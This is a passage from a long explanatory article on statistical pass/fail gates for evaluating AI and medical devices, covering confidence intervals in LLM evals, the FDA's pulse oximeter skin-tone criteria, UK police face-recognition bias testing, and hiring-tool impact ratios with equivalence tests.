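Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) are more critical of the bootstrap, though their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mainly criticizes intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which averages of many independent results follow a normal curve. For proportions, the CLT interval is the Wald interval. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests of each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. CLT and bootstrap intervals both fell short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval contained the true accuracy only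 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size. On two real benchmarks, with 20 and 15 questions, some of the CLT intervals had zero width because a model had answered all or none of the questions correctly.

The simulations favor the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. They also tried other distributions and fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small samples, but they generally did no worse than the CLT intervals. The Bayesian advantage was greater in harder cases. For F1, the bootstrap intervals were inadequate, but a Bayesian model of true and false positives and negatives did well. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right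 coverage at every sample size.

The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to. André and colleagues report the median across many models, which hides the worst cases. Bowyer and colleagues average over simulations that include accuracies close to 0% and 100%, where the bootstrap does worst. Gates usually set thresholds of 80% or more, which puts them near the upper of these extremes. Both sets of experiments also count misses on either side of the interval together, but for a gate, a miss is harmful only when the lower end is too high. The example of 98 correct answers out of 100 shows that such misses can be common even when the sample seems large enough.

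### Which interval to use

For sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, the bootstrap has no advantage over the exact bound. It is worth using only for measures without a suitable formula, and only when the subgroup is large enough. The cut-offs below are rough and assume a 90% threshold and one-sided 95% bounds.

| Independent cases in the subgroup | Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy | AUC, F1 and similar measures |
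|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 29 | Inconclusive, whatever the score | Inconclusive |
| 29 to about 100 | Exact bound | Bayesian interval for F1; in place of AUC, exact bounds on sensitivity and specificity |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Exact bound, or Wilson if small overruns are acceptable | Percentile bootstrap, unless the score is close to perfect |
| More than 1,000 | Exact or Wilson bound | Percentile bootstrap |

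The relevant count is the number of diseased patients for sensitivity, and the size of the smaller group, diseased or healthy, for AUC. A subgroup of 400 patients that includes 20 with the disease therefore belongs in the first row for both measures. A Bayesian bound with a uniform prior can replace the exact bound on a proportion, but it is slightly more lenient. It would pass a model that finds 28 of 28 cases, which a model with a true sensitivity of 90% does 5.2% of the time.

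When patients contribute several images each, it is safest to combine the results into one per patient, as the IDx-DR trial did, and use the exact bound. If the gate must be based on individual images, the developer can resample patients when there are at least about 50. With fewer patients, or with a nearly perfect score, the developer can divide the number of images by the design effect and apply the Wilson formula to get a rough interval that does not shrink to a single point.

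## Pulse oximeters: a gate on the gap between skin tones

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Hospitals have used pulse oximeters since the 1980s, long before modern AI. In January 2025, the FDA proposed numerical limits on how much an oximeter's errors may differ between people with light and dark skin. The agency's AI draft, issued the same month, has no comparable limits.

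### How an oximeter can pass and still miss low oxygen

A pulse oximeter estimates arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2), the percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. Measuring SaO2 itself requires a blood sample from an artery. The oximeter instead shines red and infrared light through the finger to produce an estimate, SpO2. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the ratio of the two absorptions indicates the saturation. The device uses the part of the signal that changes with each heartbeat, which should cancel out anything constant, including the pigment melanin. According to the FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), this correction appears to be insufficient.

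Bias is the average of SpO2 minus SaO2. Positive bias is the dangerous kind, because the patient seems to have more oxygen than they do. Arms, the root mean square error, combines bias with scatter, the standard deviation of the errors around their average:

Arms = √( average of (SpO2 − SaO2)² )

Arms² = bias² + scatter²

Under its 2013 guidance, the FDA looked for an Arms of no more than 3% as a point estimate. The minimum study had ten participants, and Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ* notes that at least two had to have dark skin. Suppose an oximeter has a scatter of 2 points for everyone, no bias in eight light-skinned participants and a bias of +3 points in two dark-skinned ones. Its Arms is 2.0% for the first group and 3.6% for the second. Over all ten participants it is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13), or 2.4%, so the device passes.

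In December 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how often patients had a true oxygen saturation below 88% despite a reassuring pulse oximeter reading of 92% to 96%. At their hospital, this was true of 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7%, with a 95% interval of 8.5% to 16.0%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%, 2.7% to 4.7%). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients.

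These percentages depend partly on how common low oxygen was in each group. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, raises this problem with such comparisons. If low oxygen was more common among the Black patients, a larger share of their normal readings would be wrong even on an unbiased device. The AUC for detecting low oxygen at the Michigan hospital does not depend on how common it is, and was also lower for Black patients, at 0.84 against 0.89. The review found the same tendency in 17 of 18 retrospective studies. Most of this evidence uses race or ethnicity as a stand-in for skin tone, which varies widely within any racial group.

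### Two panels and a larger study

The FDA convened expert panels in November 2022 and February 2024. The 2022 panel concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin and that this put them at greater risk. It also cited other factors that affect performance, such as poor blood flow to the finger. The panel recommended a standard way of assessing skin colour and a lower maximum for Arms.

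An FDA proposal described in the agency's *Summary Minutes* (2024) would keep the 3% limit on Arms but require devices to meet it with statistical significance, not just with a point estimate. To have an 80% chance of passing, a device would need a true Arms of about 2.1% to 2.5%. The proposal would therefore tighten the standard without changing the limit, for the same reason that a gate on a lower confidence bound is stricter than a gate on the observed score.

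The proposal also raised the minimum study size from ten participants to 24. Karla Ballman, a biostatistician on the panel, pointed out that a study of 24 people might have enough statistical power overall but not for the six people in one skin tone category. Several other members also thought 24 was too few.

The panel also asked where the limits on the gap between skin tones came from. FDA staff said that the limits balanced clinical relevance against what good oximeters could achieve, and also that they reflected the statistical power available with 24 participants. Statistical power is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the harm a biased reading does to a patient does not depend on the size of the study. The FDA later raised the recommended study size to 150 people but kept the same limits.

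### The draft as a gate

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which healthy adults breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples.

| Part of the gate | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Participants | 150 or more |
| Skin tone groups | Monk Skin Tone 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, each at least 25% of participants |
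| Readings | 3,000 or more pairs of SpO2 and SaO2, spread over saturations of 70% to 100% |
| Overall accuracy | Arms below 3% |
| Gap between groups | Largest difference in bias below 3.5 points at saturations of 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above 85% |
| Gap by measured skin colour | The same two limits for a 100-point change in skin colour angle |

The Monk Skin Tone scale is a chart of ten shades that staff compare with the participant's forehead. The skin colour angle, formally the individual typology angle, comes from an instrument that measures lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*):

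angle = arctan( (L* − 50) / b* ) × 180/π

At a b* of 15, skin with an L* of 65 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light, and skin with an L* of 35 has an angle of −45°, which counts as dark. The FDA wants this measurement taken where the sensor touches the skin, since a forehead can be much darker than a fingertip. At least half of the darkest group should have a forehead angle of −50° or lower, so that a manufacturer can't fill the group with people who only just qualify.

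A device must meet all three performance criteria with 95% confidence, so no correction for multiple tests is needed. Because the criteria measure error, the upper end of the confidence interval must be below the limit, whereas for sensitivity the lower end must be above it. The maximum of 30 pairs per person stops a manufacturer from reaching 3,000 pairs by taking 125 from each of 24 people, which would show little about how errors vary between people.

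The FDA also wants the analysis to include everyone enrolled and every pair of readings, even incomplete ones, but it does not specify what value to assign to a missing reading. An oximeter can display nothing when its signal is weak, which the FDA's 2024 briefing suggests as a way to make devices less sensitive to skin pigment. Withholding doubtful readings may well be safer, but it can also improve the measured accuracy, just as a filter that rejects difficult images can. If blank readings are more common in dark-skinned people, the Arms and the gap between skin tones may not reflect this.

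### A limit on the gap and a floor for each group

A floor requires the device to work well enough in each group, which for a measure of error such as Arms means setting a maximum for each group. A limit on the gap requires only that the groups' results be close together, whether they are good or bad. The draft combines a gap limit with a maximum on the overall Arms, and a device can satisfy both while performing badly in the group with the darkest skin.

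The table shows three invented devices at saturations above 85%. The darkest group supplies 25% of the readings. The figures are true values, without sampling error. To meet the floor, a device needs an Arms below 3% in each group.

| | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, lighter groups | +1.1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Bias, darkest group | +2.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Scatter, lighter groups | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
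| Scatter, darkest group | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Arms, lighter groups | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Arms, darkest group | 3.2% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Overall Arms | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Gap in bias | 1.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Meets the overall and gap limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meets the floor in each group | No | No | Yes |

Device A reads too high for everyone, and the gap limit does not count error that the groups share. Device B has the same bias in every group, but its readings are twice as scattered in dark-skinned people. The draft's gap criteria compare only average errors, so only the limit on overall Arms restricts scatter in the darkest group, and that limit is loose. If a quarter of the readings come from the darkest group, and the device makes no errors on anyone else, that group's Arms can approach 3/√0.25, or 6%, before the overall figure reaches 3%.

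A floor on Arms is not enough either, as Device C shows. Its Arms is the same in both groups, but it reads a point too low in light-skinned patients, which causes false alarms, and a point too high in dark-skinned patients, which causes missed illness. A gap limit rightly blocks this device.

Members of the 2024 panel raised the same problem. Jeffrey Feldman, an anaesthesiologist, suggested asking whether performance was clinically acceptable for all patients, whatever their skin tone, instead of considering only the difference between groups. Ben Saville, a statistician, questioned how much a difference matters when both groups are within acceptable limits. Adding an Arms limit for each group to the existing criteria could address both concerns. A minimum for each group on the share of low-oxygen cases that the device detects would be better still, since doctors use the device to detect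 low oxygen.

Evidence from English hospitals supports that choice of measure. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for home use. The study compared 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 intensive care patients and measured skin colour with an instrument. Readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in a typical patient with dark skin than in one with light skin. The root-mean-square error (Arms) showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

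The effect on diagnosis was much larger. The researchers counted how often a device read above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or lower, which could lead a patient at home not to seek help. Depending on the model, this happened 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin as in patients with light skin. On the worst model, the rate was 62% for dark skin and 27% for light skin. False alarms, however, were less common in patients with dark skin.

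A small bias can have such a large effect because many patients are close to the cut-off. If a patient's true saturation is 92%, an unbiased oximeter with a scatter of 2 points reads above 94% about 16% of the time. A bias of +1.5 points raises that to about 40%, but raises the device's Arms only from 2.0% to 2.5%.

Martin and colleagues therefore suggest that the draft's 1.5-point limit may be too loose. Their argument is strong, but because of the confidence requirement, a device whose true gap was exactly 1.5 points would pass that criterion only about 2.5% of the time. The concern applies more to devices with smaller gaps, which can pass but may still miss more illness in dark-skinned patients. The patients in the study were also critically ill, often with poor blood flow to the fingers, so the differences may be smaller in people at home.

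The gap limits may also be too loose for diagnosing sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Naresh Punjabi, a lung specialist on the 2024 panel, objected that the proposed limit of 3.5 points was larger than the 3-point fall in saturation that doctors use to identify the condition. A constant bias would not affect the measured fall, but oximeter bias tends to change with saturation. The draft would allow a gap between skin tones of zero at 96% and 1.4 points at 92%. A true fall of 4 points, from 96% to 92%, would then appear as 4 points in a light-skinned patient and 2.6 in a dark-skinned one, which is too small to count. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones.

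### Thirty-four oximeters and 24 people

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) compared 34 oximeters under four sets of rules. The researchers lowered the blood oxygen of healthy adults in a laboratory and tested each device on at least 24 participants, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin. They designed the study before the draft came out, based on what the FDA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had said about their plans.

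| Rules | Devices that passed in cohorts of 24 |
|---|---|
| ISO standard of 2017 (Arms up to 4%) | 28 of 34 |
| FDA guidance of 2013 (Arms up to 3%) | 22 of 34 |
| Anticipated ISO standard (Arms and gap) | 21 of 34 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria (Arms and gaps) | 1 of 34 |

Only 11 of the 34 devices had a more positive bias in dark-skinned participants than in light-skinned ones. More devices passed when the cohorts were larger, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included. These results do not support reading the last row as evidence that nearly every oximeter on the market is unfair to people with dark skin.

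A rough calculation shows how much the size of the cohort matters. Suppose the average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 24 people in three equal groups, the 95% interval for the gap between the lightest and darkest groups extends about 1.6 points either side of the observed gap. Even if the observed gap is zero, the interval crosses the 1.5-point limit, so no device with this much variation can pass. With 150 people, the interval extends only 0.6 points either side, so a device passes if its observed gap is below about 0.9 points. A device with a true gap of 0.5 points passes this comparison about 91% of the time, and one with a true gap of 1 point passes about 38% of the time.

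The figure of 1 in 34 therefore mainly reflects testing strict criteria on a sixth as many people as the draft recommends. It is weak evidence of how many devices would pass the gate as the FDA proposed it. The agency expects some oximeters already on sale to pass without significant hardware or software changes. These data are compatible with that expectation, but nobody has yet shown it to be true with the full 150 participants.

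Twelve of the study's 34 devices failed the old 3% limit, which applied only to the point estimate, and six failed even the 4% limit. An earlier laboratory study with 34 participants, *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, had similar results. Five of its 11 devices exceeded 3%, and nine performed worse in the darkest skin than in the lightest. The 23 devices without a detected difference in the larger comparison may still perform differently across skin tones, because a small cohort can easily miss a gap that matters.

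### Cost, access and the hospital ward

Industry groups object most strongly to the figure of 150 participants. *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, called it arbitrary. They said that testing laboratories lacked the capacity for such large studies and that shortages could follow, particularly of sensors for newborns. They and the manufacturer Medtronic wanted the FDA to follow the revised ISO standard instead. A 2025 draft of that standard calls for 24 participants, including six from the three darkest Monk categories, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. The FDA's draft would require at least 38 people in its darkest group.

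The objection has some merit. The Manufacturers Association says that the FDA based its figure on data from a borderline device, and a better device can be validated with fewer people. If person-to-person variation were 0.8 points instead of 1.5, a device with no true gap would pass the 1.5-point comparison about nine times in ten with 24 people. The draft allows for adaptive studies, which adjust the sample as data accumulate. A rule that fixed the limits and the confidence level, but set a smaller minimum number of people for each skin tone group, would allow testing of very consistent devices to finish early.

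However, smaller studies would not help most manufacturers unless the FDA also gave up the confidence requirement. The 34-device test suggests that good devices fail by chance when a study has only 24 people and strict limits. If the FDA used point estimates instead, a study of that size would let devices with large gaps pass by chance. The larger study therefore protects both patients and manufacturers of good oximeters.

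Lost access is a more serious concern. Julian Goldman, an anaesthesiologist on the 2024 panel, worried that strict criteria would remove cheap oximeters from the market during an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic. AdvaMed warned that companies might avoid FDA review by selling their devices as wellness products, which the draft does not cover. To reduce the burden, the FDA has offered to review new labels within 30 days if a manufacturer shows that an existing device performs comparably across skin tones. It also proposes to publish a list of these devices.

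*Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a report by a *Lancet Global Health* commission, lists low-quality oximeters that fail in darker skin as one of three problems with oxygen equipment that need further action. A label could help buyers choose, but the American Medical Association complained that the draft does not require manufacturers to disclose known weaknesses. Voluntary reporting has a poor record. Sleep Review describes an analysis that found a term for race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016. Some manufacturers may have tested a range of skin tones without saying so in the summary, but buyers would not know.

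Another objection is that healthy volunteers with warm, still hands are easy to measure. EquiOx, an FDA-funded study of critically ill patients in San Francisco, found an Arms of 3.9%, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*. Average bias was −2.4 points in White patients, −1.5 in Black patients, −1.9 in Hispanic patients and −1.4 in Asian patients. If race could stand in for skin tone and sampling error were ignored, the largest gap, 1.0 point, would be within the draft's limit. The Arms would still fail the draft's overall accuracy requirement. Readings were too low on average, which hid the dangerous errors, those that were too high. The American College of Cardiology (2025) reported that 20% of readings were too high and that patients with dark skin had a larger share of these.

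Doctors treat low oxygen as soon as they find it, so hospital data contain few low readings and cannot simply replace the laboratory test. Only 16% of the blood samples in the English study had a saturation of 92% or lower, while the draft's limits extend down to 70%. Feldman opposed adding ward studies to the application because of their cost. The laboratory study could remain the gate for release, and manufacturers could then check the same skin tone groups in hospitals, where poor blood flow may widen the gap.

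### Where the rule stands

The draft is still not in force. Taylor reported in October 2026 that finalising it was among the FDA's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027, below the AI guidance. ISO was still revising its own standard when Martin and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

Manufacturers have begun to advertise performance across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an Arms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a sensor that the FDA cleared in July. That is well below 3%, but an overall Arms cannot show that the gap between skin tones is small. The overall Arms would also be 1.6% if a sensor read, on average, 1.5 points too high for the quarter of participants with the darkest skin and 0.5 points too low for everyone else, with scatter of about 1.35 points. The gap would then be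 2 points, which exceeds the draft's limit for saturations above 85%.

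## Face recognition and hiring tools: when no significant difference counts as a pass

The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters makes the manufacturer prove that the gap in accuracy between skin tones is small. In British tests of police face recognition and under American hiring rules, a gap often counts against the system only if the data show that chance is an unlikely explanation. Small tests can rarely show that, so a lack of data helps the system pass.

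### Seven people with false alerts

Live face recognition compares people walking past a street camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score reaches a chosen level, called the match setting. Raising the setting reduces false alerts, but the software then misses more people on the watchlist.

In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that police in London and South Wales were using (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). During five real deployments, 405 recruits, mostly extras from acting agencies with some police cadets, walked past the cameras about ten times each. NPL later replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men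 and women. The recruits were not in that collection, so any match was a false alert.

At the default setting of 0.60, the software recognised 89% of recruits whose photographs NPL had added to the watchlist. Seven people had false alerts: four Asian, three Black and none White, although White people made 45% of the walks. At 0.56, the software recognised 94%, but 33 people had false alerts: 22 Black, eight Asian and three White.

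NPL called the system equitable if it met any of three conditions: performance did not vary between groups, the variation was not statistically significant, or it made no practical difference. The imbalance was statistically significant at a setting of 0.56 but not at 0.60, so the system passed at 0.60, and Mansfield recommended that setting or higher.

The second condition is a weak basis for that verdict. With only seven people, a test can detect only an extreme imbalance, and this one was fairly extreme. Comparing White recruits directly with Asian and Black recruits combined gives a p-value of about 0.02. Choosing that comparison after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the data hardly suggest equal treatment.

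The software recognised Black women on the watchlist 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. Under the same rule, this difference also counted as equitable because the p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points.

NPL did not correct for multiple tests. A correction would have made its rule even more lenient, because differences would have been harder to detect and a system passes when NPL detects none. In a gate that requires proof of good performance, such a correction makes passing harder.

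A better argument for the 0.60 setting is that false alerts would be rare. Mansfield estimates about one per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000, and at that rate even a large relative gap between groups would affect few people. That argument depends on each group's error rate, and NPL could have set a limit on that rate directly.

### A search through 19 million photographs

Police also use face recognition after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's Cognitec software with photographs of 401 people from the 2022 study and about 180,000 custody images, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies*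 (2025), which the Home Office published that December.

The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the collection that return someone who scores above the match threshold. NPL ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the collection and 3,513 for people who were.

| Match setting | Right person found | False positives: Asian (98 people) | Black (111) | White (168) | Black women (60) |
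|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate was also higher for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%). Almost all of that gap came from Black women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%.

Loosening the setting from 0.80 to 0.70 shrinks the ratio of Black to White false positive rates from more than 100 to about four, but widens the gap between them from five percentage points to 39. The percentage-point gap matters more to the people affected because it measures additional errors. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because a White rate of 0.04% implies a single false positive, and one more would have halved the ratio. The difference between the groups is still very unlikely to be due to chance (p <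 0.001), and a rough 95% interval for the rate among Black women alone runs from 5% to 15%.

At 0.85, NPL judged the variation not statistically significant, which its criteria again count as equitable. The observed rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for every other group except Asian men. The same pattern is clear at 0.80. The difference was still real at 0.85, but errors had become too rare to demonstrate it with a sample of 60 women.

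A false match harms someone in the database, whom the police may then investigate. That person is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the suspect's photograph. NPL therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the searches followed the ethnic and sex mix of arrests. At a setting of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, compared with 1% of arrests in NPL's figures, and Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests. NPL notes that the mix of people searched for can affect the result more than the software's bias does. This is true of the totals, but the mix does not explain why a group's share of false candidates would be several times its share of arrests.

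### What the police did with the setting

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

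Some of the leads lost in the fall to 14% were false, so that figure doesn't measure how many correct identifications the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive but lost about seven correct matches in a hundred. The loss in practice was probably higher, since NPL used clear photographs and suspects often appear in blurred video. The council had to weigh false positives against missed matches, but it chose the setting without a limit on the error rate in any group.

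The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which setting the police use. The Home Office said only that the search finds the right person over 99% of the time at the operational setting. If that figure comes from NPL's test, the setting must be about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the search found the right person only 97.4% of the time. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test collection, which gives each search many more chances of a false match.

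The Home Office defends the system by saying that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. But a November 2026 report by police inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* article.

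The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. In December 2025 it said that the software could run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes the same product as "without bias" and says forces can adopt it from 2027. The second description claims much more than the first, because a test that finds no significant difference may have found a very small one, or may have included too few people to detect a large one.

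The November announcement also promises a law requiring independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces that break the rules. It does not specify how large a gap would count as bias, or who would have to prove it.

### Essex: two readings of a few false alerts

Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition after a Cambridge University study of the system. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, disclosed the pause in March 2026. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. They also counted six false alerts, four of them for Black participants, who made up 24% of the observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as calling this imbalance unlikely to be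 due to chance alone, but "suggestive rather than conclusive". If each false alert independently had a 24% chance of involving a Black participant, four or more of the six would do so about 3% of the time.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the Corsight software in the same month, again with the video from 2022. At a match setting of 55 on Corsight's scale, three people had false alerts: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that this is too few to reveal a difference between groups, and on that basis considers the software equitable at 55. Essex Police (2026) then announced that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The announcement overlooks the Cambridge result and treats NPL's shortage of data as reassurance.

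The Corsight evaluation contained a better rule. College of Policing guidance suggests that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 should trigger a false alert, and NPL applied this limit to the group with the highest rate. At a setting of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women was 2.7 per 1,000, so the software failed. But NPL applied the limit only where the difference between groups was significant, and the difference was not significant at a setting of 55.

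Applying the limit at 55 anyway gives an expected rate for Black women of 0.8 per 1,000, just within the limit. The upper confidence bound is about 2.2 per 1,000, far outside it, because the estimate rests on one woman out of 60. A gate based on the upper bound would have withheld approval for a watchlist of that size until NPL had tested more people.

### The four-fifths rule

American hiring law has dealt with small numbers for much longer. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may then have to show that the selection method is related to the job.

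The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 0.8 may not indicate it if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In an example the agencies gave in 1979, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants (20%) and three of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, the Black rate would have been higher, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone.

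That is sensible as a rule for deciding when to accuse an employer. If two groups of 50 applicants have the same true selection rate of 50%, the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines also let the agencies consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure at other employers. NPL's criteria include no similar way to resolve the uncertainty.

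In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against adverse impact. The order did not repeal the underlying statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

### An audit without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that includes the source of the data, the number of applicants, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median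 in place of the selection rate.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio however fair their tool is, but it sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied. The law is therefore a disclosure rule, not a deployment gate, though other discrimination laws still apply and a bad ratio could help an applicant who sues. It also doesn't require a confidence interval, so readers have to use the number of applicants to judge how far to trust each ratio.

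The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is the wrong cut-off for excluding groups too small to measure precisely. The auditor could omit a group of 1,900 from an audit of 100,000 applicants, even though that is plenty for a precise estimate. A group of ten would have to stay in an audit of 500, although its ratio would be almost meaningless.

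Few employers publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software assists decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't check that decision. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

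Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, which had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases. The law was still in force then, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

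### Fifty applicants in each group

Suppose a screening tool selects 25 of 50 men (50%) and 18 of 50 women (36%). The impact ratio is 36%/50%, or 0.72, which is below four-fifths. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of 0.16. The tool therefore passes under a rule that blocks only significant differences.

A lower confidence bound on the ratio gives the opposite result. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

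SE = √( (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) )

With these figures, SE = √(0.0356 + 0.02) = 0.236. The one-sided 95% lower bound is

0.72 × e^(−1.645 × 0.236) = 0.49

The data are compatible with the tool selecting women at half the rate of men, so a gate that requires the lower confidence bound on the ratio of women's to men's selection rates to reach 0.8 blocks the tool.

The table shows what happens with more data. The unfair tool's true selection rates are 50% for one group and 36% for the other, and the fair tool's are 50% for both. The percentages are approximate.

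| People in each group | Unfair tool passes the significance test | Unfair tool passes the bound | Fair tool passes the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 2% | 30% |
| 100 | 47% | 1% | 47% |
| 250 | 11% | Under 1% | 80% |
| 500 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 97% |

The fair tool passes the significance test about 95% of the time at every sample size. Under that test, a vendor with an unfair tool has the best chance of passing if it tests as few people as possible. The bound largely removes that incentive, but it also makes a fair tool tested on 50 people per group fail more often than it passes, as the last column shows. Low selection rates require much larger samples. If a fair tool selects only 10% of applicants, it needs about 2,200 people in each group, rather than 250, for an 80% chance of passing.

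### Testing for equivalence

Statisticians' standard way to avoid confusing "no difference found" with "no difference that matters" is an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test assumes that the groups are equal and checks whether the data contradict that, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the gap is too large, and the system passes only if the data contradict that assumption. The non-inferiority test that Seah and colleagues applied to X-rays without drains is the one-sided version.

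The tester first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable. For hiring, the four-fifths rule suggests that the ratio of two groups' selection rates should lie between 0.8 and 1.25, where 1.25 is the same limit with the groups swapped (1/0.8). The tester then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out ratios of 0.8 or less and the other to rule out ratios of 1.25 or more. Passing both is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between the two limits.

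For the tool with 50 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from 0.49 to 1.06. The interval includes both 1 and values far below 0.8, so the tool could treat men and women equally or be seriously unfair. The result is inconclusive, but a significance test has no such category.

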